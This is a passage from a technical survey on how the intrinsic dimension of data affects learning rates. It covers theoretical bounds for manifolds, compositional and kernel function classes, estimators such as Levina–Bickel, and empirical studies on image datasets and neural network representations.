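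One of their examples is a mixture of m narrow Gaussian clusters, where the variances of all coordinates within a cluster add up to at most σ². This distribution has dimension zero at coarse scales because it looks like m points. The expected Wasserstein distance between the sample and the distribution is at most 12·√(m/n) until n reaches m/(16σ²·log(1/σ)). With ten clusters and σ = 0.001, that is about 90,000 examples, where the bound is 0.13. Since the clusters have a density in all D dimensions, the distance eventually falls no faster than n^(-1/D) if D is above 2.

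These changes of speed occur in some distributions and are not artifacts of the proof. Weed and Bach construct distributions whose Wasserstein distance to the n-sample empirical measure follows a given curve at every n, up to constant factors. The curve can be any that falls no faster than 1/n, has an exponent that only decreases as n grows, and eventually becomes a power law. Even the best choice of n points improves on this distance by at most a constant factor.

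### Trading dimension against distortion

A maximum distance from a low-dimensional set is sensitive to outliers, so Gottlieb and colleagues use an average. Suppose we can replace each training input by a stand-in such that the stand-ins have doubling dimension d and lie at an average distance η from the originals. They call η the distortion. If the space has diameter 1, the Rademacher complexity of functions with Lipschitz constant L and values between −1 and 1 is at most a constant times

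L·(n^(-1/(d+1)) + η)

Replacing an input by its stand-in changes a function's value by at most L times the distance between them, so the average score against random signs changes by at most L·η. The earlier bound for doubling spaces applies to the stand-ins. To bound a classifier's error, we divide the sum of that bound and L·η by the required margin, then add the training loss and terms that shrink roughly as n^(-1/2).

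A higher-dimensional set can usually pass closer to the data, so η tends to fall as d rises. Suppose some data lie at an average distance of 0.1 from a two-dimensional set and 0.01 from a five-dimensional one. Leaving out constants, the bound with a thousand examples is 0.20 for the two-dimensional set and 0.33 for the five-dimensional one. With a million examples it is 0.11 for both, and with a billion it is 0.10 and 0.04. More data cannot reduce η for a given set, so the best dimension rises with n.

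Finding good low-dimensional stand-ins for the data is a hard optimization problem. Gottlieb and colleagues relax it to a linear program, round the solution, and prove that both the dimension and the distortion are within constant factors of the best possible. They acknowledge that these factors are very large, and the factor on the dimension appears in the exponent of the rate. The first step of the construction alone can raise the dimension from d to 4d + 1. With a rate of n^(-1/(d+1)), d = 2, and a million examples, that increases the rate term from n^(-1/3) = 0.01 to n^(-1/10) ≈ 0.25.

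In Euclidean space, principal component analysis (PCA) does the corresponding job exactly. It finds the k-dimensional flat subspace with the smallest mean squared distance from the data. Writing η for that squared distance, Gottlieb and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity of linear functions w·x with |w| ≤ 1 and |x| ≤ 1 by

17·√(k/n) + √(η/n)

Each input can be split into a part inside the subspace and a part perpendicular to it. Linear functions on the first part form a k-dimensional class. The perpendicular parts mostly cancel when summed with random signs, so η is divided by n here, and its contribution to the bound goes to zero as n grows.

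In this case, however, there is no real trade-off, because the bound is smallest with no subspace at all. Then k = 0 and η is the mean squared length of the inputs, which is at most 1. This makes the bound at most 1/√n, which is less than the first term alone for any k of 1 or more. Gottlieb and colleagues also note that their bounds do not explain reports that PCA improves accuracy.

For Lipschitz functions, removing the thin directions can help a great deal. PCA would find the long directions of the thickened cube, because the inputs vary far more along them. If the target doesn't depend on the thin directions, a learner that first projects the inputs onto the long directions keeps the fast rate well past σ^(-d) examples. If the target does depend on the thin directions, projecting can leave an error of up to about Lσ, which more data won't reduce.

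### Tubes around a manifold

The tube of radius ρ around a manifold consists of all points within ρ of it. Jiao, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds*, study the network that best fits noisy labels when the inputs have a density inside such a tube. For any δ between 0 and 1, they bound the squared error by about

n^(-2β/(2β+d_δ)), where d_δ is of order d·log(D/δ)/δ²

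up to logarithms of n and a factor that is polynomial in D and d_δ but grows without limit as δ approaches 1. The effective dimension d_δ has to be below D.

The dimension d_δ in the rate comes from a random projection. The network first multiplies the input by a matrix with d_δ rows, chosen to change the distance between any two points of the manifold by at most a fraction δ. A smaller δ requires more rows. The other layers then approximate a function of only d_δ variables. The matrix can send two different points of the tube around the manifold to the same point, in which case the network makes the same prediction for both. The tube must therefore be thin, with a radius of at most about n^(-β/(2β+d_δ)) for the network size that gives this rate.

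For MNIST images, with D = 784 and d = 13, the effective dimension is 383 at δ = 1/2 and above 86 for any δ, ignoring the constant in d_δ. At 87 dimensions and β = 1, halving the squared error takes about 10^13 times as many examples, compared with 181 times for d = 13. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) sketches an extension of a Bayesian method to the same tube model and gets the same factor of log D.

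Jiao, Shen and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the effect of D on the rate can be removed, and they attribute the effect to the tube being D-dimensional. For a tube of fixed radius, the effect cannot disappear in the limit of many examples. Once the spacing between examples is small compared with the tube's thickness, learning a function that varies across the tube is an ordinary D-dimensional problem, and Stone's lower bound applies.

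At coarser scales, log D can be avoided for some targets. Balls of radius 2ρ around the centres of a ρ-cover of the manifold also cover the tube, so for Lipschitz targets the k-nearest-neighbour argument gives a squared error of about n^(-2/(2+d)) + L²·ρ², with no D in either exponent. Smoother targets are harder to handle. Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning*, prove the rate n^(-2β/(2β+d)) for any smoothness β, up to logarithms, if the tube's radius shrinks slightly faster than n^(-1/(2β+d)). The best local fit uses neighbourhoods of width n^(-1/(2β+d)), so this condition keeps the noise below the scale the learner resolves.

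Their result covers a network trained by gradient descent, whereas the earlier network theorems assume a perfect fit to the training data. But it requires impractically wide networks. Even for D = 2 and β = 1, each layer must have more than n^1738 units. For 60,000 images with D = 784, d = 13 and β = 1, the tube's radius would have to be below about 10^(-43), and the bound contains a power of log n that exceeds 10^1300.

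So one theorem has a mild factor and a poor exponent, and the other has the right exponent and an astronomical factor.

### Dimension as a function of scale

In each of these results, the error depends on the dimension of the data at the scale the sample can resolve. The relevant dimension therefore varies with scale, and hence with the number of examples. The local dimension that Kpotufe uses for nearest neighbours also depends on the size of the ball around the query, and in experiments, adding noise to images changes the dimension mainly at fine scales.

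Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Minkowski Dimension of Deep Nonparametric Regression*, build this into the definition. They leave out a region of probability τ, cover the rest with about r^(-p) cubes of side r, and show that the squared error of the best-fitting network is at most about

τ + r^(2β) + r^(-p)/n

up to constants and logarithms. The first term is the cost of ignoring the rare region, and the other two balance as in Nakada and Imaizumi's theorem. As n grows, the best τ and r shrink. Smaller cubes and a larger region to cover usually raise p, which they call the effective Minkowski dimension.

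The main example is a Gaussian distribution, whose support is the whole D-dimensional space. If the standard deviation in the i-th direction falls like e^(-θi), the effective dimension is √(log n/θ), which grows with n until it reaches D. For θ = 1 it is 2.6 at a thousand examples, 3.7 at a million and 4.6 at a billion. These values are a better guide to the trend than to the error, because at a million examples a correction term in the theorem still removes about 70% of the exponent.

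The formula is looser when the standard deviations fall like i^(-ω), where it gives an effective dimension of n^((1+1/ω)/ω). With ω = 10, the second direction has a thousandth of the spread of the first, so a million examples look almost one-dimensional, but the formula gives an effective dimension of 4.6. For β = 1 and large D, the resulting bound starts to rise after about 600,000 examples, although a learner could always ignore the extra data.

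The effective dimension can also grow without any noise. Zhang and colleagues point to mixtures of several sources, each with its own low-dimensional support. A source that supplies 1% of the inputs can add at most 1% of the largest possible squared error, so a learner can ignore it until the error on the other 99% is about that small. If the rare source fills ten dimensions and the others lie on curves, the error falls at the slower ten-dimensional rate from that point on.

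## Can learning be fast when the data are truly high-dimensional?

Learning can be fast even when the inputs fill all D dimensions, provided the target has more structure than smoothness alone. Suppose each input has 1,000 independent numbers and the target is a Lipschitz function of two of them. With noisy labels, a learner that uses only those two numbers has a squared error of about n^(-2/(2+2)) = n^(-0.5). A learner that allows any Lipschitz function of all 1,000 has an error of about n^(-2/1002), or n^(-0.002). Ignoring constants, 10,000 examples reduce the first error to 0.01 and the second only to 0.98. To halve its error, the first learner needs four times as many examples and the second needs about 10^151 times as many.

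The first learner doesn't have to know the two relevant inputs in advance. It can fit a predictor to each of the 499,500 pairs and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data. Constants aside, choosing among M candidates this way adds about log(M)/n to the squared error. Here that is 13/n, or 0.0013 at 10,000 examples. With ten relevant inputs, log M rises only to 54, so the search still needs few extra examples, but it can take a great deal of computation because there are 2.6 × 10^23 subsets to try.

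The table lists five assumptions that weaken or remove the exponent's dependence on D. In the first three rows, the functions of k variables are Lipschitz.

| Assumption on the target | Exponent of the squared error, noisy labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on k inputs or directions | 2/(2+k) | The learner has to find them |
| Sum of functions of k variables each | 2/(2+k) | Error grows with the number of functions; no interactions among more than k variables |
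| Composition of functions of k variables each | 2/(2+k) | Errors can grow from step to step; the best fit may be infeasible to compute |
| Barron class | about 1/2 | A limit on high frequencies, which can be severe for large D |
| Kernel class | 1/2 or more | About D/2 derivatives |

### A few directions

The target may depend on k weighted sums of the inputs instead of k single inputs. Finding these sums requires estimating about k·D weights, which adds about k·D/n to the squared error. For k = 2 and D = 1,000, this term is larger than n^(-0.5) until n reaches about 4 million.

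Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, shows that a network with a single hidden layer of unlimited width, and output weights whose total size is at most B, can exploit such directions even when they are not specified in advance.

- The largest gap between training and test error is about B/√n in any dimension, apart from a factor for the size of the inputs. No mixture of hidden units can fit random signs better than the best single unit, and a ReLU unit can fit them no better than a linear function, up to a constant factor.
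- For a Lipschitz function of k directions, the approximation error falls as about B^(-2/(k+1)).
- The two errors balance when B is about n^((k+1)/(2(k+3))), which gives an excess risk of about n^(-1/(k+3)), up to a logarithm.

Without the structure, the same argument gives a rate of n^(-1/(D+3)). With the structure, the bound still has a factor of √D if each input is bounded separately, so for k = 2 and D = 1,000 it drops below 1 only at about 30 million examples.

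Bach's guarantee assumes that the learner can find the best hidden unit to add at each step, which is NP-hard in general. Bach found no polynomial-time algorithm that keeps the guarantee and left open whether one exists.

Real targets may depend only approximately on a few directions. Hammond (2026), in *Geometric Stability and Sample Complexity for Compositional Function Priors*, studies targets of the form g(Ax + h(x)), where the matrix A picks out k directions and h is a nonlinear correction of size r. Up to constants, the logarithm of the number of functions needed to cover this class to accuracy ε is at most

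k·D·log(1/ε) + (r/ε)^(D/s) + (1/ε)^(k/β)

where s and β are the smoothness of h and g. The middle term hardly matters while ε is much larger than r. At finer accuracies the learner faces a D-dimensional problem. This is a real cost, because the class contains small functions of all D inputs, of size up to about r.

However, Hammond's theorem requires s > D/2, which keeps the exponent D/s below 2. In 1,000 dimensions, the correction must have more than 500 derivatives. This smoothness condition therefore provides much of the protection from the curse of dimensionality. The constants also depend on D.

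### Sums and compositions

If the target is a sum of 1,000 Lipschitz functions of one variable each, the learner can estimate each function with a squared error of about n^(-2/3). When the inputs are independent, the total error is about 1,000·n^(-2/3), or 0.1 at a million examples. But such a sum cannot represent the product of two inputs. Allowing a function for every pair of inputs fixes this, but there are 499,500 pairs, and the error for each function is about n^(-1/2). The total error then falls below 1 only at about 2.5 × 10^11 examples, unless most pairs contribute nothing.

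A composition of simple functions can let all the inputs interact. Suppose we pair up 1,024 inputs and feed each pair into a function of two variables, then pair up the 512 results and repeat. After ten levels and 1,023 functions, a single number remains. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proved that sparsely connected networks with a suitable architecture attain the best possible rate for compositions, up to logarithmic factors. When all the functions are Lipschitz, the exponent is 2/(2+k), where k is the largest number of variables that any one function takes. For the tree of pairs, k is 2 and the exponent is 0.5.

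Later steps can magnify errors from earlier ones. If each function can double an error in its input, an error at the lowest level may grow 512-fold after passing through the other nine. A step that is rougher than Lipschitz can also lower the exponent. For example, a square root turns an error of 0.01 near zero into one of 0.1.

### Barron classes and kernel classes

A function can be written as a mixture of waves of different frequencies. Barron's condition, which Jiao and colleagues include in their review, limits the sum of the waves' amplitudes, each weighted by its frequency. If this sum is C, the function is an average of hidden units of size about C. Averaging r of these units drawn at random approximates the function with an error of about C/√r in any dimension.

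This also gives a learning rate. A network with r units has about r·D parameters, and fitting them to noisy labels adds about r·D/n to the squared error. Balancing this against C²/r gives

squared error ≈ C·√(D/n)

up to logarithms. For C = 1 and D = 1,000, that is about 0.03 at a million examples. The catch is that C can depend on D. When we multiply functions of different inputs, their total amplitudes multiply too. If each of 1,000 functions has a total amplitude of 1.1, their product can have one of about 10^41, even if its values never exceed 1.

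The weighted sums that a kernel method can build with weights of limited size form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), whose norm measures each function's complexity. For functions of norm at most B, the largest gap between training and test error is again about B/√n in any dimension.

Assuming that the target has a finite kernel norm is much stronger than it looks. Bach analyses the kernel of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with random hidden weights, and finds that a function needs about D/2 bounded derivatives to guarantee a finite norm. With D = 1,000 inputs, that is about 500 derivatives. Stone's exponent for squared error, 2β/(2β+D), equals 1/2 when β = D/2, so n^(-1/2) is the ordinary rate for targets this smooth. Under the kernel assumption, the dimension appears in the smoothness condition instead of the exponent.

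A Lipschitz target usually has an infinite norm. Functions of finite norm can approximate it, but in 1,000 dimensions, approximating it to within 0.1 may require a norm of about 10^500.

The kernel doesn't benefit from a small number of relevant directions either. Bach shows that a function of a single weighted sum of the inputs can have about D/2 derivatives and still lie outside the RKHS. The network with limited output weights can put all its hidden units along the relevant direction. But the kernel's norm is based on the squared density of the weights over all directions, so it becomes infinite when the weights concentrate on one direction.

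### Representing a function and learning it

The number of parameters needed to represent a function can be very different from the number of examples needed to learn it. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that deep networks succeed because useful functions are compositions of functions of a few variables. They cite a theorem that a network with one hidden layer needs about ε^(-D) parameters to approximate such a function of D variables to within ε, while a deep network that mirrors the function's structure needs about D·ε^(-2). With D = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10^1000 parameters against 100,000.

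They also prove that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time has this compositional structure. The proof translates the computation into a circuit of polynomial size, in which each gate has only a few inputs.

With unlimited computing time, a learner would also need few examples to learn a small circuit. In a circuit with 10,000 two-input gates and 1,000 binary inputs, each gate takes about 31 bits to describe, so there are at most about 2^310,000 such circuits. By the argument for finite classes, any of them that fits somewhat more than 21 million noiseless examples almost certainly has an error below 1%.

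Finding a circuit that fits the data is the hard part. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich and others that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all circuits of polynomial size if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. Compositional structure therefore cannot fully explain the success of deep networks, because functions that no efficient method can learn also have it.

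Some subclasses are easier to learn. Danhofer and colleagues report that convex optimization can learn a sum of s products of binary inputs from about s²·D examples. Staircase functions, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, are another easier subclass. Each term multiplies the previous one by a new variable, so a learner that has found x₁ can use it to find x₂. If the training data also included examples for every intermediate function in the composition, a learner could learn any efficiently computable target.

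A network with few parameters can still need many examples. Jiao and colleagues describe networks with unusual activation functions, such as rounding down to a whole number, whose approximation error for Hölder functions falls exponentially with a width parameter. But Stone's lower bound applies to every method, so these networks need at least as many examples as the bound requires to learn an arbitrary Hölder function. Each of their few parameters may need enormous precision, and so can carry a lot of information.

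### Locality in convolutional networks

The first layer of a convolutional network processes small patches of adjacent inputs and applies the same weights to every patch. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025), a doctoral thesis, examines which of these two features speeds up learning. The targets are sums of random functions, each depending on t adjacent inputs. The learner is a kernel method that compares patches of s adjacent inputs, like an infinitely wide convolutional network whose weights barely change during training.

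Without label noise, and when the learner's patch size s is at least the target's patch size t, the squared error falls as about n^(-2β/s), where β is roughly the smoothness of the target. This is the noiseless exponent from the earlier table with s in place of D. For β = 1/2, halving the error takes 8 times as many examples if s = 3 and 512 times as many if s = 9, however long the input is. The exponent depends on the learner's patch size even if the target's patches are smaller. If the learner's patches are too small for the target, the error stops falling. Applying the same weights to every patch improves only the constant.

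Favero derives this exponent with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and the exponent closely matches simulations. Danhofer and colleagues likewise credit the small patches rather than the shared weights.

Kernels of deep convolutional networks can adapt to the size of the patches that the target depends on. In Favero's analysis, each pair of adjacent inputs has a fixed length, so 1,000 inputs amount to 500 angles. If the target has two derivatives and depends on a single block of four adjacent inputs, Favero proves a bound on the squared error with an exponent of about 0.57 for the deep convolutional kernel, compared with 0.008 for a fully connected one. But the relevant inputs must lie close together. The advantage disappears if the target depends on the first and last of the 1,000 inputs, because the smallest block that contains both is the whole input.

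A hierarchical architecture is not enough by itself to make learning fast. Favero also considers targets generated by random, infinitely wide deep convolutional networks. Even when a learner's kernel matches such a target perfectly, its error falls with sample size at an exponent of only 0.006, and no other method can do better. Each patch in these networks passes on an unlimited number of values, whereas each step in Schmidt-Hieber's compositions takes only a few numbers from earlier steps.

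### From ideal learners to trained networks

Schmidt-Hieber's theorem for compositions, like the network theorems for manifolds, assumes a nearly perfect fit. Favero points out that such results give no guarantee for stochastic gradient descent. The kernel results do correspond to gradient descent, but only for infinitely wide networks whose features stay fixed during training.

For networks that learn their own features, proofs of fast learning cover only special cases. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) proves that three-layer networks trained one layer at a time by gradient descent on Gaussian inputs can efficiently learn a class of hierarchical targets. They do so because each layer reduces the number of dimensions the next has to search. The guarantee for staircase functions also relies on layer-by-layer training, and on a specialized architecture.

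Favero also studies diffusion models trained on strings from random grammars, in which each symbol expands into several symbols at the level below. In this theory, the number of examples needed to learn the grammar's rules grows polynomially with context length, because the network can group parts that appear in similar contexts. The theory predicts that models trained on too few examples produce samples that are coherent locally but not globally. Experiments on text and images agreed, and samples were coherent over longer distances with more training data or longer training.

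## How low is the intrinsic dimension of real data, and does learning get harder as it rises?

Common estimates put the intrinsic dimension of image datasets between about 7 and 43, while the images have between 784 and 150,528 pixel values. Neural networks tend to need more examples on datasets with higher estimates. The ranking of datasets by estimated dimension is more reliable than the estimates themselves. The usual formula gives about 30 for generated images whose dimension could be as high as 128, and about 3 for a video of a rotating hand, whose frames lie on a one-dimensional curve.

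### From neighbour distances to a dimension

Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, derived the formula behind most of these estimates. Take a point x and the distances T₁, T₂, ..., T_k to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order. If the data occupy d dimensions and their density is roughly constant near x, the number of examples within distance t grows as t^d. An example within T_k of x then lies within s·T_k with probability s^d, for any s between 0 and 1. It follows that log(T_k/T_j) averages 1/d over the k − 1 closer neighbours, which gives

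estimate at x = 1/(average of log(T_k/T_j) over j = 1, ..., k − 1)

If the three nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the two logarithms are log(1.2/1.0) = 0.182 and log(1.2/1.1) = 0.087. Their average is 0.135, so the estimated dimension is 1/0.135 = 7.4. Distances of 1, 2 and 3 would give an estimate of 1.3. Neighbours at nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume is close to its surface. In 20 dimensions, half of the volume lies in the outer 3.4% of the radius.

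Levina and Bickel calculate that dividing the sum of logarithms by k − 2 instead of k − 1 removes the bias, which in the example halves the estimate to 3.7. The estimate at one point is still very noisy. Its variance is d²/(k − 3), which is infinite for three neighbours, and for d = 20 and k = 20 the standard deviation is 4.9. They therefore average the estimates over all points in the dataset and over values of k from 10 to 20. Many later studies use a variant by MacKay and Ghahramani that averages the logarithms over all points and then inverts the average.

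Levina and Bickel's estimate was 2.1 for 1,000 points from a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions. It was 4.3 for 698 images of an artificial face in which only the lighting and two angles of the head varied. It was 3.1 for 481 video frames of a hand rotating along a curve, although such frames have d = 1, like the turntable photographs. Levina and Bickel call 3.1 reasonable because representing all the poses takes several basic views, such as front, back and profile. But the number of basic views measures the dimension of the flat space containing the curve, which can be high even though the curve itself has dimension 1. Noise in the frames may also have raised the estimate, because it adds a similar amount to every distance and so pushes the ratios towards 1.

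### Generated images with a known limit

Nobody knows the true dimension of a set of photographs, so Pope, Zhu and colleagues first tested the formula on generated images in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021). They used BigGAN, a network that turns 128 random numbers into a colour picture, and fixed all but a few of the numbers at zero. The generator cannot add dimensions, so the number of free inputs is an upper limit on the dimension of its pictures. With ten free inputs, the estimates settled near 10 for pictures of basenjis (a dog breed) and below 10 for some other subjects, such as coffee, perhaps because those pictures did not use all the inputs.

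The test was harder to pass at other dimensions. The table gives the estimates from 10,000 basenji pictures.

| Free inputs | Estimate, k = 5 | Estimate, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 9.3 | 11.8 |
| 16 | 15.7 | 19.0 |
| 32 | 23.5 | 27.9 |
| 64 | 28.7 | 31.9 |
| 128 | 28.5 | 31.3 |

With 20 neighbours, the estimates are above the limit for up to 16 free inputs, so they must be too high there. From 32 free inputs onwards they are below the limit, and between 64 and 128 they stop rising. An estimate of 30 from a dataset of this size could therefore come from data with either 30 or 128 dimensions.

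### Why the estimates stall

The number of data points limits how high a dimension can be measured. An older method, the correlation dimension, counts the pairs of points closer than r and measures how fast the count grows with r. In d dimensions, a tenfold increase in r multiplies the count by 10^d. But n points form only about n²/2 pairs, so the dimension measured over a tenfold range of r cannot exceed about 2·log₁₀ n. Eckmann and Ruelle (1992) made this argument for time series in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*. The limit is 8 for 10,000 points and about 12 for the 1.3 million training images of ImageNet. Measuring a dimension of 43 this way would take more than 10^21 images.

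Nearest-neighbour formulas can give higher estimates because they use a much narrower range of distances, but they make a stronger assumption, that the density is constant within the ball holding a point's nearest neighbours. If 10,000 points fill 32 dimensions, a ball that holds 20 of them is about 82% as wide as a ball that holds them all, so the density is unlikely to be constant within it. Levina and Bickel attribute the underestimation mainly to this shortage of close neighbours. They also doubt that calibrating the formula on data of known dimension would solve the problem, since the size of the error depends on the distribution.

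Sample size also affects the estimate when the dimension is low. Levina and Bickel drew points from a five-dimensional Gaussian distribution with strongly correlated coordinates, so the points formed a thin cloud around a line. A hundred points looked one-dimensional, but 2,000 began to fill out the space around the line. An estimate therefore describes the dimension at a particular scale, as with the thickened cube.

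### Estimates for real images

Pope and colleagues applied the pooled formula to seven datasets: the MNIST digits, house numbers (SVHN), faces (CelebA) and four collections of photographs of many subjects.

| Neighbours | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | MS-COCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 9 | 13 | 22 | 26 |
| 5 | 11 | 14 | 18 | 17 | 21 | 33 | 38 |
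| 10 | 12 | 18 | 22 | 24 | 25 | 37 | 43 |
| 20 | 13 | 19 | 23 | 26 | 26 | 36 | 43 |

Most of the apparent dependence of the estimates on the number of neighbours, k, is probably an artefact. The estimates vary roughly in proportion to (k − 2)/(k − 1), which is 0.5, 0.75, 0.89 and 0.95 for the four rows. Dividing by this factor gives 14, 14.7, 13.5 and 13.7 for MNIST and 26, 28, 28 and 27 for CIFAR-10, and the estimates for the generated pictures follow the same pattern. The factor would appear if the sum of logarithms were divided by k − 2 instead of the k − 1 in the paper's formula. Dividing by k − 2 is correct when averaging separate estimates but not when pooling them. If that is the cause, the estimates with three neighbours are about half as large as they should be, and the choice of k matters little.

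The choice of formula matters much more. For CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues got 21 from the Levina–Bickel formula with five neighbours and 96 from a variant that corrects for curvature and uneven density. They got 11 from TwoNN, which uses only the two nearest neighbours, and 7 from a method based on paths between neighbouring points. TwoNN even gave MNIST a higher estimate than CIFAR-10, at 15. They preferred the Levina–Bickel formula because the others were far off on the basenji pictures with ten free inputs. That is a fair reason to use it at ten dimensions, but at 40 we know only that its estimates tend to be too low. Binnie and colleagues note that there are many estimators and little guidance on how to use them reliably.

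### Do higher-dimensional data take more examples?

Generated pictures also allow an experiment that doesn't require estimating intrinsic dimension. Pope and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 classifier to tell generated basenjis from generated beagles. They generated the pictures with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs. For each number of inputs, they trained the network on samples of increasing size, each time until it fit every training example. The more free inputs the pictures had, the more examples the network needed to reach a given error on 1,700 test pictures.

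They then kept 128 free inputs and increased the size of the pictures from 16 × 16 to 256 × 256 pixels. This raised the number of pixel values from 768 to 196,608 but had little or no effect on the number of examples needed. The result agrees with the theorems in which D does not appear in the exponent. However, the resizing only copied or dropped pixels, so the larger pictures contained no new detail. A higher-resolution camera records finer texture and more sensor noise, which can raise the intrinsic dimension as well as D.

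The results for real images were less consistent. For pairs of classes from four datasets, all resized to 32 × 32 pixels, the highest estimates of intrinsic dimension were about 11 for MNIST, 13 for SVHN, 18 for CIFAR-10 and 22 for ImageNet. The error curves mostly followed this order, but some crossed at small sample sizes, and the SVHN and CIFAR-10 curves were closer together than expected from their estimates. Accuracy on the full datasets also depends on more than dimension. CIFAR-100 has a slightly lower estimated dimension than CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, and the best published accuracy at the time was 93.5% on CIFAR-100 and 99.4% on CIFAR-10.

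Pope and colleagues also raised the dimension of CIFAR-10 by adding random noise. They drew the noise from a cube of 256 to 2,560 dimensions, placed at a random orientation among the 3,072 pixel values, so the noisy images had at least that many dimensions. The estimated dimension rose only to between 20 and 28 for 256 noise dimensions and between 136 and 197 for 2,560. Error again mostly rose with dimension, but the cause is unclear. Noise in ten times as many dimensions is also about three times as large overall, so the network might have needed more examples simply because the images were harder to see.

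The last experiment used printed characters in various fonts, with up to four kinds of random transformation: scaling, shifting, rotating and shearing. With five neighbours, the estimated intrinsic dimension rose from 3.2 without transformations to 9.4 with all four, and the network needed more examples as it rose. A finite collection of characters and fonts has dimension zero, so the 3.2 describes only the spacing between characters.

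None of these experiments fits an exponent, and the order of their curves is not enough to establish an n^(-1/d) rate. Learning would also take more examples at a higher dimension if the error were K/n with K growing exponentially with d, as for classes separated by a margin.

### Natural and medical images

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, repeated the comparison with four datasets of natural images and seven of medical scans, such as chest X-rays and brain MRIs. They trained six convolutional networks on two-class tasks with 500 to 1,750 examples. Within each group, the test loss generally rose with the estimated dimension. But the loss rose more steeply for medical images, and networks did much worse on them than on natural images at a similar dimension and sample size.

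Their explanation is a property they call label sharpness, the largest value, over pairs of images, of the difference in labels divided by the distance between the images. With labels of 0 and 1, it is the reciprocal of the smallest distance between two images from different classes, so high sharpness means a small margin. A small tumour can change a scan's label while barely changing its pixels. The measured sharpness was about 2.5 times as high for the medical datasets.

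In the nearest-example bound, the target's Lipschitz constant multiplies n^(-1/d). Konz and Mazurowski use label sharpness as an estimate of this constant, so the formula predicts a higher loss for medical images at every dimension. It does not predict the steeper slope in their plots of the logarithm of the loss, because multiplying the loss by a constant shifts its logarithm by the same amount at every dimension. They found that including label sharpness made the formula fit better, but they acknowledge that other differences between the two kinds of images could be responsible.

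The range of sample sizes is also too narrow to test the exponent. For d = 20, n^(-1/d) falls by only 6% between 500 and 1,750 examples, so nearly all the variation in the plots comes from differences between datasets and networks.

### The dimension of learned representations

Many researchers estimate the dimension of a network's internal activations instead of its inputs. Yu and colleagues' bound for embeddings uses this dimension. Konz and Mazurowski found that test loss also rises with the estimated dimension of the last hidden layer, which was usually no higher than the dimension of the images.

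The estimates typically rise in the first part of the network and fall later. But Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the true dimension never rises from one layer to the next if the layers are Lipschitz, as most common ones are. The reason is that a map with Lipschitz constant L sends any ball of radius ε into a ball of radius Lε. If N(ε) balls cover the inputs, the same number of balls, each L times as wide, cover the outputs. The dimension is the exponent that describes how fast N(ε) grows as ε shrinks, so it stays the same or falls. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension even in relative terms, since no consistent bias could turn a falling sequence into a rising one.

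In three language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the activations for different texts moved apart in the early layers. Distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, so their ratios shrank towards 1 and the intrinsic dimension estimates rose. The estimates closely followed an entropy that measures how evenly the activations' variance is spread over directions.

But the theorem concerns the limit of very small balls, and the error at a given n depends on coarser scales. Suppose a layer multiplies the eight thin directions of the earlier thickened square (d = 2, D = 10, thickness 0.01) by 100. The true dimension is 10 before and after. With 10,000 examples, however, the data look roughly two-dimensional before the layer and ten-dimensional after it, and a Lipschitz function of the new representation is harder to learn from that many examples than a Lipschitz function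 of the old one. A rising dimension estimate can therefore reflect a real change at the scale of the sample.

Location encoders are networks that turn a longitude and latitude into a vector of 256 or 512 numbers. They can be used to test dimension estimators because their inputs lie on a sphere, so their outputs have dimension at most 2. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (Rao, Rußwurm and colleagues, 2025) estimated the dimension from 100,000 places on land. The Levina–Bickel formula gave about 2 for an encoder called SatCLIP and 11 for another called GeoCLIP. The places were roughly 40 kilometres apart, and an encoder whose output changes completely over a shorter distance will look high-dimensional at that spacing. A formula based on angles instead of distances gave 8 for one version of SatCLIP.

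Rao and colleagues found that encoders with higher-dimensional outputs did better on tasks such as predicting air temperature. But when they trained a small network on top of an encoder, lower-dimensional activations in that network were associated with better performance. A general-purpose representation has to retain information for many tasks, while a network trained for one task can discard information that task does not need.

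Yet in image models, lower-dimensional representations go with higher accuracy even before any training on the task. *IDEST* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) compared 33 vision models trained without labels. On four datasets, models whose representations had a lower estimated dimension tended to allow more accurate linear classifiers, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. The models also differed in size and training method, so the correlation alone does not show that low dimension caused the higher accuracy.

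Their estimator measures the total length of the shortest network of lines connecting n points. Since neighbouring points are about n^(-1/d) apart, this length grows as n^(1 − 1/d), and the slope on logarithmic axes gives d. For evenly spaced points on a helix, the estimate correctly approaches 1. TwoNN fails there because each point's two nearest neighbours are equally far away, so the logarithm of the ratio of their distances is zero and the estimate is infinite. But the new estimator has difficulty at high dimension because the slope changes little with d, from 0.95 at d = 20 to 0.975 at d = 40.

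### One dataset, several dimensions

*Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) proposes that image datasets consist of separate manifolds with different dimensions, roughly one manifold per class. A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere, which is hard to believe of a dataset that contains both the digit 1 and the digit 8.

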